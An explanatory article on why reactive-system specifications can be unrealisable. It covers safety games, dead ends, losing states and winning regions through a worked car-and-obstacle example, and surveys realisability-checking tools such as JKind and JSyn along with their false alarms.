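# Explaining unrealisable specifications through the states that have no safe behaviour

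## What it means for a specification to be unrealisable

A reactive system is a computer system that keeps exchanging signals with its surroundings for as long as it runs. Finkbeiner, in *Synthesis of Reactive Systems*, gives hardware circuits, communication protocols and embedded controllers as typical examples, and contrasts them with programs that read input, produce output and stop. Reactive synthesis is the automatic construction of such a system from a specification, a set of logical formulas that fix what the system must and must not do. A synthesis tool either returns a controller that meets the specification whatever the surroundings do, or reports that no such controller exists, which means the specification is unrealisable.

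Engineers have used synthesis to build an arbiter for a standard on-chip bus and a driver for an Intel Ethernet controller. More recently, they have used it in robotics. In *Realizability Is Not Enough*, Conner, Luzier and colleagues (2026) synthesise the supervisor of a small quadcopter, the program that decides which of the robot's capabilities to start next.

### Inputs, outputs and turns

Synthesis divides the variables of a specification between the system and the environment. The system is the controller, and it sets the outputs. The environment is everything the controller does not control, and it sets the inputs. In the robot supervisors of Conner and colleagues, an output starts a capability such as motion planning, and an input reports whether the capability succeeded. The supervisor can start planning a path, but it cannot control whether the door on that path is open.

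The variables are usually Boolean. A state is one assignment of true or false to all of them, so ten variables give 1,024 states, and a run is an infinite sequence of states. At each step of a run, the environment sets the inputs, and then the system, which has seen them, sets the outputs. *Synthesis of Reactive(1) Designs* (Bloem, Jobstmann and colleagues, 2011) uses this order. Some papers reverse it, which can change whether a specification is realisable. Suppose that an output o must be true at exactly those steps where an input i is true. If the environment moves first, the system can satisfy this specification by copying i to o. *The Challenges in Specifying and Explaining Synthesized Implementations of Reactive Systems* (Kress-Gazit and Torfah, 2019) has the system move first. It counts the specification as unrealisable because the system would have to guess the input.

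Designers commonly write requirements in linear temporal logic (LTL), which adds operators about time to the ordinary "and", "or", "not" and "if". The formula □p ("always p") holds at a step if p is true at that step and every later one. The formula ○p ("next p") holds if p is true at the following step, and ◇p ("eventually p") holds if p is true at that step or a later one. Many papers write G, X and F instead of □, ○ and ◇. The operators can be combined. For example, □(r → ◇g) requires that every request r get a grant g, at the same step or later, and □◇p requires p to be true infinitely often, because at every step p must be true then or later.

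### Assumptions and guarantees

Few useful controllers could cope with an environment that might do anything, so a specification usually has two parts. Assumptions are conditions that the designer assumes the environment will meet, and guarantees are conditions that the system must meet in return. Together they form an implication, so any run that satisfies all the assumptions must also satisfy all the guarantees.

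Bloem and colleagues illustrate this with a lift. The environment controls one call button per floor, and the system controls the lift's position. The specification assumes that no button is on at the start, and that each call stays on until the lift reaches that floor and then goes off. The lift must start at the first floor, be at no more than one floor at a time, and move by at most one floor per step. It may go up only if some button is on. It must eventually serve every call, and when the calls stop it must return to the first floor and park there. A controller exists that meets these requirements whenever the assumptions hold.

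An assumption makes the system's task easier, but the designer is relying on it to be true. Georgescu, Alrajeh and Uchitel (2026) point out in *Learning to adapt GR(1) specifications through degradation* that a synthesised controller is guaranteed to be correct only in runs where the assumptions hold, so it may behave arbitrarily once the real environment breaks one.

### Safety and liveness

A safety requirement rules out something bad, and any violation of it shows after finitely many steps. If the lift must move one floor at a time but jumps from floor 2 to floor 5, it violates the requirement at that step, and nothing that happens later can undo the violation. Formally, a property is a safety property if every run that violates it has some position such that all runs identical up to that position also violate it.

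A liveness requirement, such as "every call is eventually served", demands that something good happen but sets no deadline. However long a passenger has waited, the lift may still come, so no finite record can prove a violation. Formally, a property is a liveness property if every finite run can be extended to an infinite run that satisfies it. Real specifications mix safety and liveness requirements, and the difference matters when a tool has to explain a failure, because the tool can point to the moment a safety requirement is violated, but a liveness requirement is violated only by a wait that never ends.

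### Strategies and realisability

A strategy for the system is a rule that chooses the outputs based on the current state, the new inputs and some memory of the run so far. The strategy is winning if every run that follows it meets the specification, whatever the environment does. A specification is realisable if the system has a winning strategy from the start, and synthesis computes one. For LTL, finite memory is always enough, so the result can be a circuit or state machine.

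Treating the environment as an opponent in a game is a way to require a controller that works for every permitted input sequence, including the least favourable. The environment need not be hostile. For example, a robot's battery may simply happen to go flat at a bad moment.

Alonzo Church posed the synthesis problem in 1957. As quoted in Thomas (2008), *Optimizing Winning Strategies in Regular Infinite Games*, he asked for a circuit that satisfies a given requirement, "or alternatively, to determine that there is no such circuit". The negative answer was part of the problem from the beginning. Büchi and Landweber solved the problem in 1969 by treating it as a game between environment and system, but for a logic that requires far too much computation to be practical. Pnueli and Rosner took the problem up for LTL in 1989. According to Bloem and colleagues, two earlier attempts with temporal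 logic had looked only for a run that satisfies the formula and had not treated the environment as an adversary. Synthesis against an adversarial environment takes time doubly exponential in the length of the formula, a result that put many practitioners off synthesis altogether.

A specification may be unrealisable because it contradicts itself or requires the system to compute something that no computer can compute. Abadi, Lamport and Wolper mention these obvious causes in *Realizable and Unrealizable Specifications of Reactive Systems*, but they focus on a subtler mistake, in which the designer specifies the behaviour of a part of the world that the system does not control. If all the requirements are safety requirements, the specification is unrealisable exactly when the environment can force a violation. Liveness requirements make the question harder. Abadi and colleagues also show that,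 for a class of specifications that covers everything expressible in LTL, either the system or the environment has a winning strategy. An unrealisable specification in this class therefore has a counterstrategy, a rule for choosing inputs that defeats every possible system.

### GR(1), the class that most tools use

Much of the work on explaining unrealisability concerns a restricted class of LTL specifications named GR(1), short for Generalised Reactivity of rank 1. Assumptions and guarantees in GR(1) take the same three forms:

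- initial conditions, which constrain the first state;
- step-by-step conditions, of the form □ψ, where ψ relates the current state to the next one;
- "infinitely often" conditions, of the form □◇p.

The turn order shows in the details. A step-by-step assumption may mention the next inputs but not the next outputs, because the environment moves before the system has chosen them. A step-by-step guarantee may mention both. The "infinitely often" conditions form the implication

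(□◇p₁ ∧ … ∧ □◇pₘ) → (□◇q₁ ∧ … ∧ □◇qₙ),

with the assumptions on the left and the guarantees on the right. The lift fits this pattern as it stands. A requirement such as □(r → ◇g) fits after the designer adds a variable that remembers whether a request is still open, and then requires that infinitely often no request be open.

Tools commonly interpret the implication strictly. The system must keep its step-by-step guarantees, such as avoiding collisions, for as long as the environment has kept its initial and step-by-step assumptions, even if the environment later neglects an "infinitely often" assumption.

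The restricted form makes the game much faster to solve. The algorithm of Bloem and colleagues needs a number of operations proportional to m·n·N², where N is the number of states and each operation handles a whole set of states at once. N grows exponentially with the number of variables, so the problem is still not easy, but it avoids one of the two exponentials of full LTL. GR(1) cannot in general express strong fairness conditions, which require that if p happens infinitely often, then q must too.

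### The arbiter: satisfiable, yet unrealisable

A specification is satisfiable if at least one run meets it. Realisability is a stronger requirement, and an example from Kress-Gazit and Torfah illustrates the difference. An arbiter controls two processes' access to a shared resource. The environment sets three inputs: the requests r1 and r2, and a signal a that indicates whether the resource is accessible. The system sets the grants g1 and g2.

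| Requirement | Formula | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| A request by process 1 eventually gets a grant | □(r1 → ◇g1) | liveness |
| A request by process 2 eventually gets a grant | □(r2 → ◇g2) | liveness |
| While a is false, neither process gets a grant | □(¬a → ¬g1 ∧ ¬g2) | safety |

Each line is reasonable, and the specification is satisfiable because some runs satisfy all three lines. For example, if r1, a and g1 are true at every step and the other variables are false, process 1 always requests and receives its grant while the resource is accessible.

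No arbiter can implement it, though. The environment can set r1 to true at the first step and keep a false for ever. Process 1's request then requires the grant g1 at some step, but the access rule forbids g1 at every step, so any arbiter must violate one of the two requirements. The environment can do this without watching the outputs, so the specification is unrealisable whichever side moves first. Sending no grant is always allowed, so the system can stay safe indefinitely, but it still loses because the request is never answered. The initial state is already a losing state, because the environment can force a violation from it.

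A specification is unsatisfiable if no run satisfies it, whatever the inputs. The arbiter's specification would become unsatisfiable if the designer added the guarantees ◇g1 and □¬g1, which contradict each other. Every unsatisfiable specification is unrealisable, but the arbiter's original specification is unrealisable even though some runs satisfy it.

The arbiter has one input sequence for which no output sequence is correct, but a specification can be unrealisable even without such a sequence. Könighofer, Hofferek and Bloem (2009), in *Debugging Formal Specifications Using Simple Counterstrategies*, cite the formula □(y ↔ ○x), which requires the output y at each step to equal the input x at the next step. If the whole input sequence were known in advance, a correct output sequence could be written down for it. But the system has to choose y first, and the environment can then choose the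 opposite x. Realisability requires that the system can build its output step by step from the past alone, and a check that pairs complete input sequences with complete output sequences does not test this.

Whether a specification is realisable also depends on its assumptions. Kress-Gazit and Torfah add the assumption □◇a, that the resource is accessible infinitely often. This makes the arbiter realisable, because it can remember the open requests, wait until a is true, and then send the grants. Georgescu and colleagues use a version of the same arbiter that is not allowed to serve both processes at once. They make the much stronger assumption □a, that the resource is never locked, although □◇a would be enough. Either assumption makes the specification realisable without changing the bus itself. Kress-Gazit and Torfah warn that an assumption of this sort is not necessarily realistic.

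### A verdict with no program to run

A programmer can debug a misbehaving program by running it again, watching it fail and working back from the failure. A designer cannot debug an unrealisable specification this way, because the tool has produced nothing to execute or simulate. Könighofer and colleagues stress this difficulty, and *Counter-Strategy Guided Refinement of GR(1) Temporal Logic Specifications* (2013) makes the same point. Könighofer and colleagues also report that, in their experience with the synthesis tools Lily and Anzu, mistakes made while writing a specification often make it unrealisable.

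Older debugging methods do not carry over well to unrealisable specifications. Some tools explain why one particular run breaks a requirement. For the arbiter, such a tool could show a run in which process 1 waits for ever. This would show only that one arbiter fails, and the designer would reasonably suppose that a better one could succeed, whereas unrealisability means that every possible arbiter fails. Methods that search for a logical contradiction also fail, often because there is none to find. Many of the unrealisable specifications in the case study of Könighofer and colleagues were satisfiable, as the arbiter specification is.

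A reader can find the problem by eye when there are only three formulas, but it is hard to see in a larger specification. The designer presumably had a working controller in mind when writing the requirements, and the answer "unrealisable" doesn't show which inputs would make that controller fail, or in which state failure had already become unavoidable.

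## States from which no safe behaviour exists

If a specification contains only safety requirements, a tool can work out exactly where failure becomes unavoidable by treating the specification as a game on a graph. Each step takes the play from one state to the next, and the system loses if it ever has to break a requirement. In *Games on Graphs*, Fijalkow, Aiswarya and colleagues (2023) trace such games to the study of automata and logic, and note that they later became important for program verification and synthesis. Safety games are among the simplest of them, and a person can solve a small one by hand.

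### Dead ends, losing states and the winning region

A dead end is a state in which some permitted input leaves the system no permitted output. The step-by-step assumptions determine which inputs the environment may choose in a state, and the step-by-step guarantees determine which outputs the system may give in reply. One such input is enough, even if the system has a permitted reply to every other input, because the environment chooses the input.

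*Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (Georgescu, Goodall et al., 2025) uses a mine pump controller as an example. Two inputs indicate whether the water is high and whether methane is present, and one output runs the pump. If the water is high, the pump must be on at the next step to prevent flooding. If there is methane, the pump must be off at the next step because pumping could cause an explosion. A state with both high water and methane is a dead end, because neither pump setting is allowed at the next step.

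A losing state is one from which the environment can force a violation, at once or later. When all the requirements are safety requirements, the environment does this by steering the play into a dead end and then giving the bad input. Every dead end is a losing state, but a state can also be losing while the system still has several permitted outputs, if each of them leads to another losing state.

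The winning region is the set of all states from which the system can meet the specification for ever. In contract-checking tools, such states are called viable.

The definitions depend on what happens when one side cannot move. Under the rules of Bloem and colleagues, the system wins a play that reaches a state where the environment has no permitted input, so such a state is never a dead end.

The state must also include everything that the requirements refer to. Suppose a requirement allows a car to brake for at most three steps in a row. Speed and position do not show how long the car has been braking, so the designer or the tool has to add a counter to the state. The current state alone then determines whether the system can still win.

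Some papers describe the same game without dead ends. In *SAT-Based Synthesis Methods for Safety Specs*, Bloem, Könighofer and Seidl assume that every choice of input and output leads to some next state, and they label some states unsafe. In this version, a forbidden output is a move into an unsafe state, and a dead end is a state from which the environment can force the play into an unsafe state in one step.

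### An example with fifteen states

In an invented example, a car approaches an obstacle on a road divided into cells. A state (d, v) consists of the gap d between the car and the obstacle, from 1 to 5 cells, and the car's speed v, from 0 to 2 cells per step. The car starts at (5, 0).

At each step the environment sets two inputs. The input x is 1 if the obstacle comes one cell closer and 0 otherwise, and the assumptions permit x = 1 only while v is above 0. The input b is 1 if another vehicle is close behind. The controller then picks a new speed w between 0 and 2, at most 1 away from v, and the gap becomes d − x − w. There are three further guarantees:

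- R1: the new gap is at least 1.
- R2: if b = 1, then w is at least v, so the car does not slow down in front of the vehicle behind it.
- R3: if v = 0 and d is at least 3, then w = 1, so the car does not stand still when it has room to move.

Engineers use synthesis for realistic versions of this problem. Uppaal's *Safe and Optimal Cruise Control* demonstrates a tool that synthesises a controller for a car that follows another. The controller decides whether to accelerate, hold the speed or brake, and must keep a safe distance.

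In the small example, the state (2,1) is a dead end. If the environment chooses x = 1 and b = 1, R2 rules out slowing down, so w must be 1 or 2. The gap would then become 0 or −1, and R1 forbids both. The states (1,1), (1,2), (2,2) and (3,2) are also dead ends, because the same input leaves no permitted speed. A stationary car is never in a dead end. With a gap of 1 or 2 it can stay where it is, and with a larger gap it can drive off at speed 1 without breaking any requirement.

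In each remaining round, the tool marks every state where some permitted input leaves the system no move except into states already marked. It stops when a round marks no new states. For each mark, the table shows an input that justifies it.

| Round | State | Input | Result of each speed that R2, R3 and the speed limits allow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1,1) | x = 1, b = 1 | w = 1 or 2: gap below 1 |
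| 1 | (2,1) | x = 1, b = 1 | w = 1 or 2: gap below 1 |
| 1 | (1,2) | x = 1, b = 1 | w = 2: gap below 1 |
| 1 | (2,2) | x = 1, b = 1 | w = 2: gap below 1 |
| 1 | (3,2) | x = 1, b = 1 | w = 2: gap below 1 |
| 2 | (3,0) | x = 0, any b | w = 1: (2,1) |
| 2 | (3,1) | x = 1, b = 1 | w = 1: (1,1); w = 2: gap below 1 |
| 2 | (4,1) | x = 1, b = 1 | w = 1: (2,1); w = 2: (1,2) |
| 2 | (4,2) | x = 1, b = 1 | w = 2: (1,2) |
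| 2 | (5,2) | x = 1, b = 1 | w = 2: (2,2) |
| 3 | (4,0) | x = 0, any b | w = 1: (3,1) |
| 3 | (5,0) | x = 0, any b | w = 1: (4,1) |
| 3 | (5,1) | x = 1, b = 1 | w = 1: (3,1); w = 2: (2,2) |

Round four adds no losing states. Only (1,0) and (2,0) are left, and in both the controller can choose w = 0 for ever, because R3 applies only when the gap is at least 3. These two states are the winning region, and the other thirteen are losing. The car starts at (5,0), which is losing, so the specification is unrealisable.

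The car is guaranteed to stay safe only if it is standing still with a gap of 1 or 2. A gap of 3 or more is worse because R3 makes a stationary car drive off, and once the car is moving, the environment can prevent it from slowing down while the obstacle comes closer.

The round in which a state gets its mark is the number of steps within which the environment can force a failure. Bloem, Könighofer and Seidl call this number the rank of the state. From (5,0) the environment needs three steps. The car moves to (4,1), then to (2,1) or (1,2), and then has no permitted reply to the third input. These numbers are not always comparable between papers. Geeraerts, Goossens and Stainer (2014), in *Synthesising Succinct Strategies in Safety Games*, count each player's move as a separate step, which roughly doubles the numbers.

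### The computation as a fixpoint

The marking rule can be written as an operation on sets of states. For any set Z, let

F(Z) = { s | ∃i ∀o : next(s, i, o) ∈ Z }

Here i ranges over the inputs permitted in state s, o over the outputs permitted in reply to i, and next(s, i, o) is the state that follows. F(Z) contains the states from which the environment can force the play into Z in one step, unless the system has no reply.

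The quantifier ∃i ("there is an input") comes first because the environment moves first and needs only one good choice. If the rule instead required every input to be bad, round one would mark only (1,2), where the car can slow down no further than speed 1 and has just one cell left, so it breaks R1 whatever the environment does. Later rounds would mark no other states. The changed rule finds the states from which no run meets the requirements, which is a test of satisfiability. A run from (5,0) can meet them. If x and b stay at 0, the car can pass through (4,1), (3,1) and (2,1) and come to rest at (2,0). It gets past the dead end at (2,1) because the bad input never comes.

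The rule uses ∀o ("for every output") because the system will choose its best reply. If one bad output were enough, the rule would mark (2,0), where picking w = 1 moves the car to the dead end (1,1), even though the controller doesn't have to pick that speed. The input is quantified first because the system sees it before replying, so the environment must find one input that defeats every output.

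The computation starts from the empty set and applies F repeatedly:

L₀ = ∅, L₁ = F(L₀), L₂ = F(L₁), and so on.

No output can lead into the empty set, so "every permitted output leads into ∅" holds exactly when there is no permitted output. F(∅) is therefore the set of dead ends, and they require no separate rule. Enlarging Z never removes states from F(Z), so each set in the sequence contains the one before it. Because there are finitely many states, the sequence must stop growing at a set L for which F(L) = L.

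A set that F leaves unchanged is a fixpoint of F, and L is the smallest one, written μZ.F(Z). F may have larger fixpoints that include states that aren't losing. In the car example, the set of all fifteen states is also a fixpoint, since the environment always has a permitted input and every permitted move leads to one of the fifteen. Using that set would make (1,0) losing merely because it leads back to itself. Starting from the empty set avoids this circularity, because a state is then marked only if a finite chain of forced moves leads from it to a dead end.

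Synthesis tools often compute the winning region directly. They use the counterpart of F for the system:

C(Z) = { s | ∀i ∃o : next(s, i, o) ∈ Z }

A state is in C(Z) if, for every permitted input, the system has a permitted output that leads into Z. The tool starts with all the states and repeatedly removes those from which the system cannot stay in the set. For the car, the set shrinks from fifteen states to ten, then five, then two. The result is the greatest fixpoint of C, written νZ.C(Z). It contains exactly the states outside L, because a state is outside C(Z) if and only if the environment can force the play out of Z or leave the system with no permitted output.

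Bloem, Könighofer and Seidl describe this as the standard textbook method. In their version, the algorithm reports that the specification is unrealisable as soon as it removes an initial state. This saves work, but the states still in the set then are not all winning. For example, if the car started at (3,0), the algorithm could stop after round two, before finding that (4,0), (5,0) and (5,1) are losing.

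They also propose faster methods, which do not work through the states in order of rank. When one of these methods finds a losing state, it identifies a larger group of losing states that share some of that state's values, then uses the whole group to find more. In the car example, the single condition "v is at least 1" describes ten losing states. An optional optimisation also removes states that the finished controller could never reach, even if they are winning. If a tool uses this optimisation, its list of removed states may therefore include winning states.

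A tool that only has to prove a specification realisable doesn't need the whole winning region either. According to Bloem, Könighofer and Seidl, a set W is enough if it contains every initial state, it contains only safe states, and the system can always keep the play inside it. If the car started at (1,0), the set containing only that state would be enough, because the car could stay there for ever. No such set exists for a car that starts at (5,0).

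### Why every state is winning for exactly one side

Abadi and colleagues showed that one side or the other always has a winning strategy. Bojańczyk's lecture notes contain a short proof of this for safety games with finitely many states. The proof turns the marks into a strategy for each side.

In a marked state, the environment chooses an input that justified the mark. Every permitted output then leads to a state marked in an earlier round, so the round number falls at each step. After finitely many steps, the play reaches a dead end, where the environment gives an input for which the system has no permitted output.

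In an unmarked state, the system can answer every permitted input with at least one permitted output that leads to an unmarked state. Otherwise, the next round would have marked the current state. By always choosing such an output, the system stays in unmarked states and always has a permitted output available. This is enough to win, because under safety requirements the system does not have to reach any particular state.

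The two sides can't both have winning strategies from the same state, because a run in which each followed its strategy would have to both meet and violate the specification. So the environment wins from every marked state and the system wins from every unmarked one. Neither strategy needs memory of earlier steps. The environment's move depends only on the current state, and the system's move depends on the current state and the new input.

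The marks therefore give the tool a counterstrategy from every losing state. The tool can also use them to decide whether the specification is realisable. The environment chooses an initial input and the system replies with an initial output, which together determine the first state. The specification is realisable if and only if, for every permitted initial input, the system has a permitted output that makes the first state a winning one.

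When goals must recur, the test stays the same, but finding the winning region takes more work. The arbiter is never in a dead end, so the marking procedure would mark no states, even though the initial state is losing.

The proof assumes that the controller sees the whole state. In many systems, each component sees only part of the state and has to act the same way in all situations it cannot distinguish. *Detecting Unrealizability of Distributed Fault-Tolerant Systems* (Finkbeiner and Tentrup, 2015) illustrates this with the Byzantine Generals' Problem. A commander sends an order to two lieutenants, the three generals exchange messages, and one of the three is a traitor. Suppose a loyal lieutenant receives the order to attack, and the other lieutenant reports an order to retreat. If the other lieutenant is lying, the loyal one must obey the commander. If the commander sent two different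 orders, the two lieutenants must agree with each other. The loyal lieutenant cannot tell these cases apart, so no rule for the lieutenants is right in every case.

Marking states one by one ignores this restriction because it lets the system choose a different output in every state. For distributed systems in general, no algorithm can decide whether a specification is realisable.

### The car fails later than it loses

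The car fails in a dead end such as (2,1), with a gap of 2 and a speed of 1. But it already had no safe behaviour at (5,0), where it was standing still with the largest possible gap. Under R3, it had no choice at the first step. At the second, after x = 1 and b = 1, it could choose between two speeds, but both led to dead ends. A designer who sees only the final state would probably conclude instead that the car should have braked earlier or driven more slowly.

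Correcting only the state where the car fails may therefore not prevent failure. Suppose the designer makes an exception to R2 that lets the car stop at (2,1) even with a vehicle close behind. The state (2,1) becomes winning, because the car can stop there with a gap of 1 or 2. But the environment can still win from (5,0). When the car is at (4,1), the environment now chooses x = 0 and b = 1, so the car has to move to (3,1) or to the dead end (2,2). If the environment chooses x = 1 and b = 1 at (3,1), the car can only move to (1,1), another dead end, so the exception has only delayed the failure by one step.

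If a run instead starts in the winning region and the assumptions hold, the system can lose only by making a bad choice at a particular step. It has a good reply to every permitted input, so the environment cannot force the play out of the region. At (2,0), for example, a controller that picks w = 1 breaks no requirement at that step, but the car is then at (1,1), and the next input can make it fail. A controller that only checks each output against the requirements would allow this move, so it must also check that the next state is in the winning region.

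Bettina Könighofer's lecture slides *Reactive Synthesis* (2024) use tic-tac-toe to show the same need to think ahead. A player who answers the opponent by taking the lower left corner loses within five moves.

The delay between loss and failure also makes testing unreliable. The environment can force a failure from any losing state, but it may not do so in a given test. If no vehicle is close behind and the obstacle stays put, the car can drive from (5,0) to (2,0) and stop safely, although every state on the way is losing. A tester who tried only such conditions could run the car many times without seeing a failure.

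### Losing states that a controller can avoid

Thirteen of the car's fifteen states are losing, but this count is a poor measure of the specification's quality. If the car started at (2,0) instead, the same thirteen states would still be losing, but the specification would be realisable because the controller could keep the car there. This controller would meet all the requirements, though it would not be very useful.

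Geeraerts and colleagues give a less trivial example, a game in which two players take turns putting one or two balls from a heap of eight into an urn. Whoever puts in the last ball loses. The starting player is in a losing state if it is their turn and the urn holds seven balls, because they must put in the last one. They are also in a losing state if it is their turn and the urn holds four, because they can only bring the total to five or six, and the opponent can then bring it to seven. The starting player can still always win the game by putting in one ball and then bringing the total to four and to seven on their next two turns, so that the opponent has to move from those totals.

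The two losing states remain part of the game, but a starting player who follows this strategy never reaches them. Geeraerts and colleagues use this to make controllers smaller. A plain table of the strategy has one line for each state in which the starting player moves, but it can omit the lines for the two losing states because they are never used.

Some losing states in an unrealisable specification may have nothing to do with the failure, because they cannot be reached. For example, a car that starts at (5,0) can never reach any of the losing states (5,1), (4,2), (5,2) or (3,2), whatever the two sides do. A designer who began with (3,2), which is a dead end, would be studying a situation that cannot occur.

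In the mine pump example, the environment has to keep the system out of the dead end, because the pump controller cannot prevent high water and methane from occurring together. Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues add the assumption that this never happens, which makes the specification realisable. The state with both is still a dead end, so if high water and methane do occur together in the real mine, the controller will have no permitted setting for the pump.

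## How checking tools find and report the failing state

The car has fifteen states, few enough to mark by hand. A flight computer or an infusion pump works with integers and real numbers, so its specification may have infinitely many states. Tools for such specifications describe a region of states with one formula, such as "the gap is below 3 and the speed is at least 1". They pass questions about these formulas to an SMT solver, a program that either finds values that make a formula about numbers and other data true or proves that none exist.

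Most of these tools grew out of contract-based design. Engineers split a system into components and write a contract for each one, with assumptions about its inputs and guarantees about its outputs. A prover can then derive properties of the whole system before anyone builds a component. Larraz, Viswanathan and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond model checking of idealized Lustre in Kind 2*, warn that such a proof assumes that some component can meet each contract. The proof is worthless if that assumption is false. Gacek, Katis and colleagues (2015), in *Towards Realizability Checking of Contracts using Theories*, built a checker for contracts that involve numbers after student teams had used contracts that no component could meet to "prove" that a microwave oven was safe.

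### Viable states

In the notation of Gacek and colleagues, a state s holds the system's outputs and internal memory, and the input i arrives separately. A contract contains only safety requirements and has three parts:

- A(s, i) holds if the assumptions permit input i in state s.
- G_I(s) holds if the guarantees permit s as the first state.
- G_T(s, i, s′) holds if the guarantees permit the system to answer i by moving from s to s′.

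A state is viable if the system can answer every permitted input for ever:

Viable(s) = ∀i: A(s, i) → ∃s′: G_T(s, i, s′) ∧ Viable(s′)

The definition is recursive, and its intended solution is the greatest fixpoint, so the viable states are exactly the winning region. A contract is realisable if and only if some state satisfies both G_I and Viable. Gacek and colleagues prove that this is equivalent to a more direct definition, in which a contract is realisable if some system starts in a permitted state, obeys the guarantees and never gets stuck on a permitted input. Viable has the advantage of being defined by the contract alone, so a tool can use it before any system exists.

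### Induction over runs of length n

Viable is defined over an unlimited number of future steps, so its formula is endless and a solver cannot evaluate it. Gacek and colleagues replace it with two checks that cover only n steps ahead.

BaseCheck(n) holds if, from some permitted first state, the system can answer n inputs in a row, whatever they are. It fails if the marking procedure would mark every permitted first state within n rounds. The car starts at (5,0), which was marked in round three, so BaseCheck(2) holds and BaseCheck(3) fails.

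ExtendCheck(n) holds if every permitted run of n steps, from any state at all, can continue for one more step whatever permitted input comes next.

The tool tries n = 0, 1, 2 and so on. If BaseCheck(n) fails, it reports that the contract is unrealisable. If both checks hold, it reports that the contract is realisable. Otherwise it moves on to the next n.

This is a form of induction. Suppose the system has a plan for answering any n inputs from its current state. ExtendCheck(n) guarantees an answer to one further input, so the plan extends to n + 1 inputs. After answering one of them, the system still has a plan for n, so the same argument applies at every later step. The verdict "realisable" is therefore sound, meaning it is true whenever the tool gives it. "Unrealisable" is also sound, since a system that cannot answer n inputs cannot answer infinitely many.

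The tool may never reach a verdict, however. Gacek and colleagues give two small contracts that show this, both with an integer as the state and no restriction on the inputs:

- The system may start anywhere and move anywhere, except that it has no permitted move from 0. This is realisable, because the system can start at 1 and stay there. But for every n, some permitted run arrives at 0 on its last step, so ExtendCheck(n) always fails.
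- The system may start at any number from 0 upwards, must subtract 1 at every step and may not go below 0. This is unrealisable, because every countdown ends. But a system that starts at n can survive n steps, so BaseCheck(n) always holds.

The endless countdown needs infinitely many states. If there are only finitely many states, BaseCheck eventually fails for every unrealisable contract. ExtendCheck can still fail at every run length, as it does for a car that starts at (2,0). The car can wait there for any number of steps and then drive to the dead end (1,1), so some permitted runs of each length get stuck.

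### A faster check that can raise false alarms

BaseCheck(n) is hard to compute because it switches between "for every input" and "there is an output" at each step. According to Gacek and colleagues, SMT solvers cannot solve even small cases. Their tool, an extension of the model checker JKind, therefore runs a simplified base check, whose formula switches only once. It tests whether every permitted run of n steps from a permitted first state can continue for one more step. When the check fails, the solver supplies a concrete run that cannot continue, which the tool can show to the engineer.

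The simplified check can reject a realisable specification because it covers every output that the guarantees permit, whereas BaseCheck lets the system choose its outputs. If the simplified check holds for all lengths up to n and a permitted first state exists, then BaseCheck(n) also holds, so a "realisable" verdict is still sound. But a failure proves only that some run gets stuck, and a better controller might avoid that run. For the car that starts at (2,0), the simplified check fails at n = 1 because the car is allowed to drive to (1,1). The tool would then report the specification as unrealisable, although the car can meet it by standing still.

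Gacek and colleagues expected such false alarms to be rare. They ran the tool on 20 component models from a flight control system, an infusion pump and the students' microwave ovens. It found 11 realisable and 7 unrealisable, and timed out after 1,000 seconds on the other two. The tool reached each verdict in less than two seconds, with n no greater than 1. The researchers confirmed all seven "unrealisable" verdicts by hand.

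JSyn, a synthesis tool based on the simplified check, later gave a clear false alarm on a puzzle game. *Validity-Guided Synthesis of Reactive Systems from Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (Katis, Fedyukovich and colleagues, 2017) describes the game, in which Cinderella looks after five buckets in a circle that can each hold two units of water. In every round her stepmother distributes one unit among the buckets, and Cinderella may empty two neighbouring ones. Cinderella is the system, and she can prevent an overflow for ever, but JSyn reported that the contract was unrealisable and printed a run of six steps.

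The run does reach a dead end. Buckets 1 and 3 hold about 1.36 and 1.83 units, and the stepmother's next pour would take both just above 2. They are not neighbours, so Cinderella can save only one of them. But she had let bucket 3 fill up over the previous three rounds without emptying it, so the run is evidence that this way of playing fails, not that the contract is unrealisable.

Checkers for real-time requirements look for a similar flaw called rt-inconsistency, in which a finite run has obeyed every requirement so far but has no continuation that obeys them all. Mavridou, Katis and colleagues (2021) note in *From Partial to Global Assume-Guarantee Contracts* that every unrealisable contract is rt-inconsistent, but an rt-inconsistent contract may still be realisable. For example, the contract with no permitted move from 0 is rt-inconsistent because a run that reaches 0 has no continuation,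 but it is realisable because a system can avoid 0.

Whether unrealisability implies rt-inconsistency depends on who chooses the next input. If a guarantee requires that a sensor input never be true, no system can enforce it, so the contract is unrealisable. Yet every run that has obeyed the guarantee so far can continue to obey it if the sensor input stays false. A checker finds the flaw only if it counts a run as stuck when at least one possible next input leaves the system with no allowed response.

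### What the machine-checked proofs established

Katis, Gacek and Whalen rebuilt the argument for the two checks in *Machine-Checked Proofs For Realizability Checking Algorithms* (2015), using Coq, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from the definitions. They proved that the two definitions of realisability agree. They also formalised the proofs that both verdicts of the exact algorithm are sound and that the simplified algorithm's "realisable" verdict is sound.

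The work revealed two mistakes in the earlier handwritten proofs. The definition of reachable states left out the initial states, and the theorem about the simplified check did not require that a permitted first state exist. Without such a state, there are no runs to test, so the simplified check holds trivially for a contract that no system can meet. Neither mistake had caused an error in the tool.

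Coq cannot check whether a definition expresses what its author meant, and some of the printed definitions are stricter than the originals. For n of 1 or more, the printed definition calls a state extendable only if every combination of input and next state is permitted, whereas the original considers only permitted runs. The printed version of ExtendCheck also covers all contracts instead of the one under test. The theorem about "realisable" verdicts therefore assumes a much stronger condition than the tool tests, so the proof by hand remains the better reason to trust those verdicts.

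JSyn turns a proof of realisability into a C program. In *Synthesis from Assume-Guarantee Contracts using Skolemized Proofs of Realizability*, Katis, Fedyukovich and colleagues (2016) gave machine-checked Coq proofs of the formulas behind this step, but only for n = 0 and n = 1, which covered all the models in their experiments.

### Cutting away regions of states

A later algorithm, JSyn-vg, avoids false alarms by computing the viable states. It removes losing states in rounds, as in the car example, but describes the remaining states with a formula F. In each round, the solver returns a formula for the combinations of state and input to which the system can respond without leaving F. The algorithm uses this formula to remove from F every state with a permitted input to which the system cannot respond in this way, even if there are infinitely many such states. When no such states remain,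 the contract is realisable if F includes a permitted first state, and unrealisable otherwise.

The difficult part is turning "some permitted input has no answer" into a condition on the state alone. This requires quantifier elimination, which rewrites a formula without its "for every" and "there is".

Katis and colleagues prove that both verdicts of JSyn-vg are sound and that it always finishes if there are finitely many states. For the contract with no permitted move from 0, JSyn-vg removes 0 in its first round and needs no further rounds, whereas the induction never ends. On the countdown, JSyn-vg still never finishes, because it removes 0, then 1, then 2, and so on.

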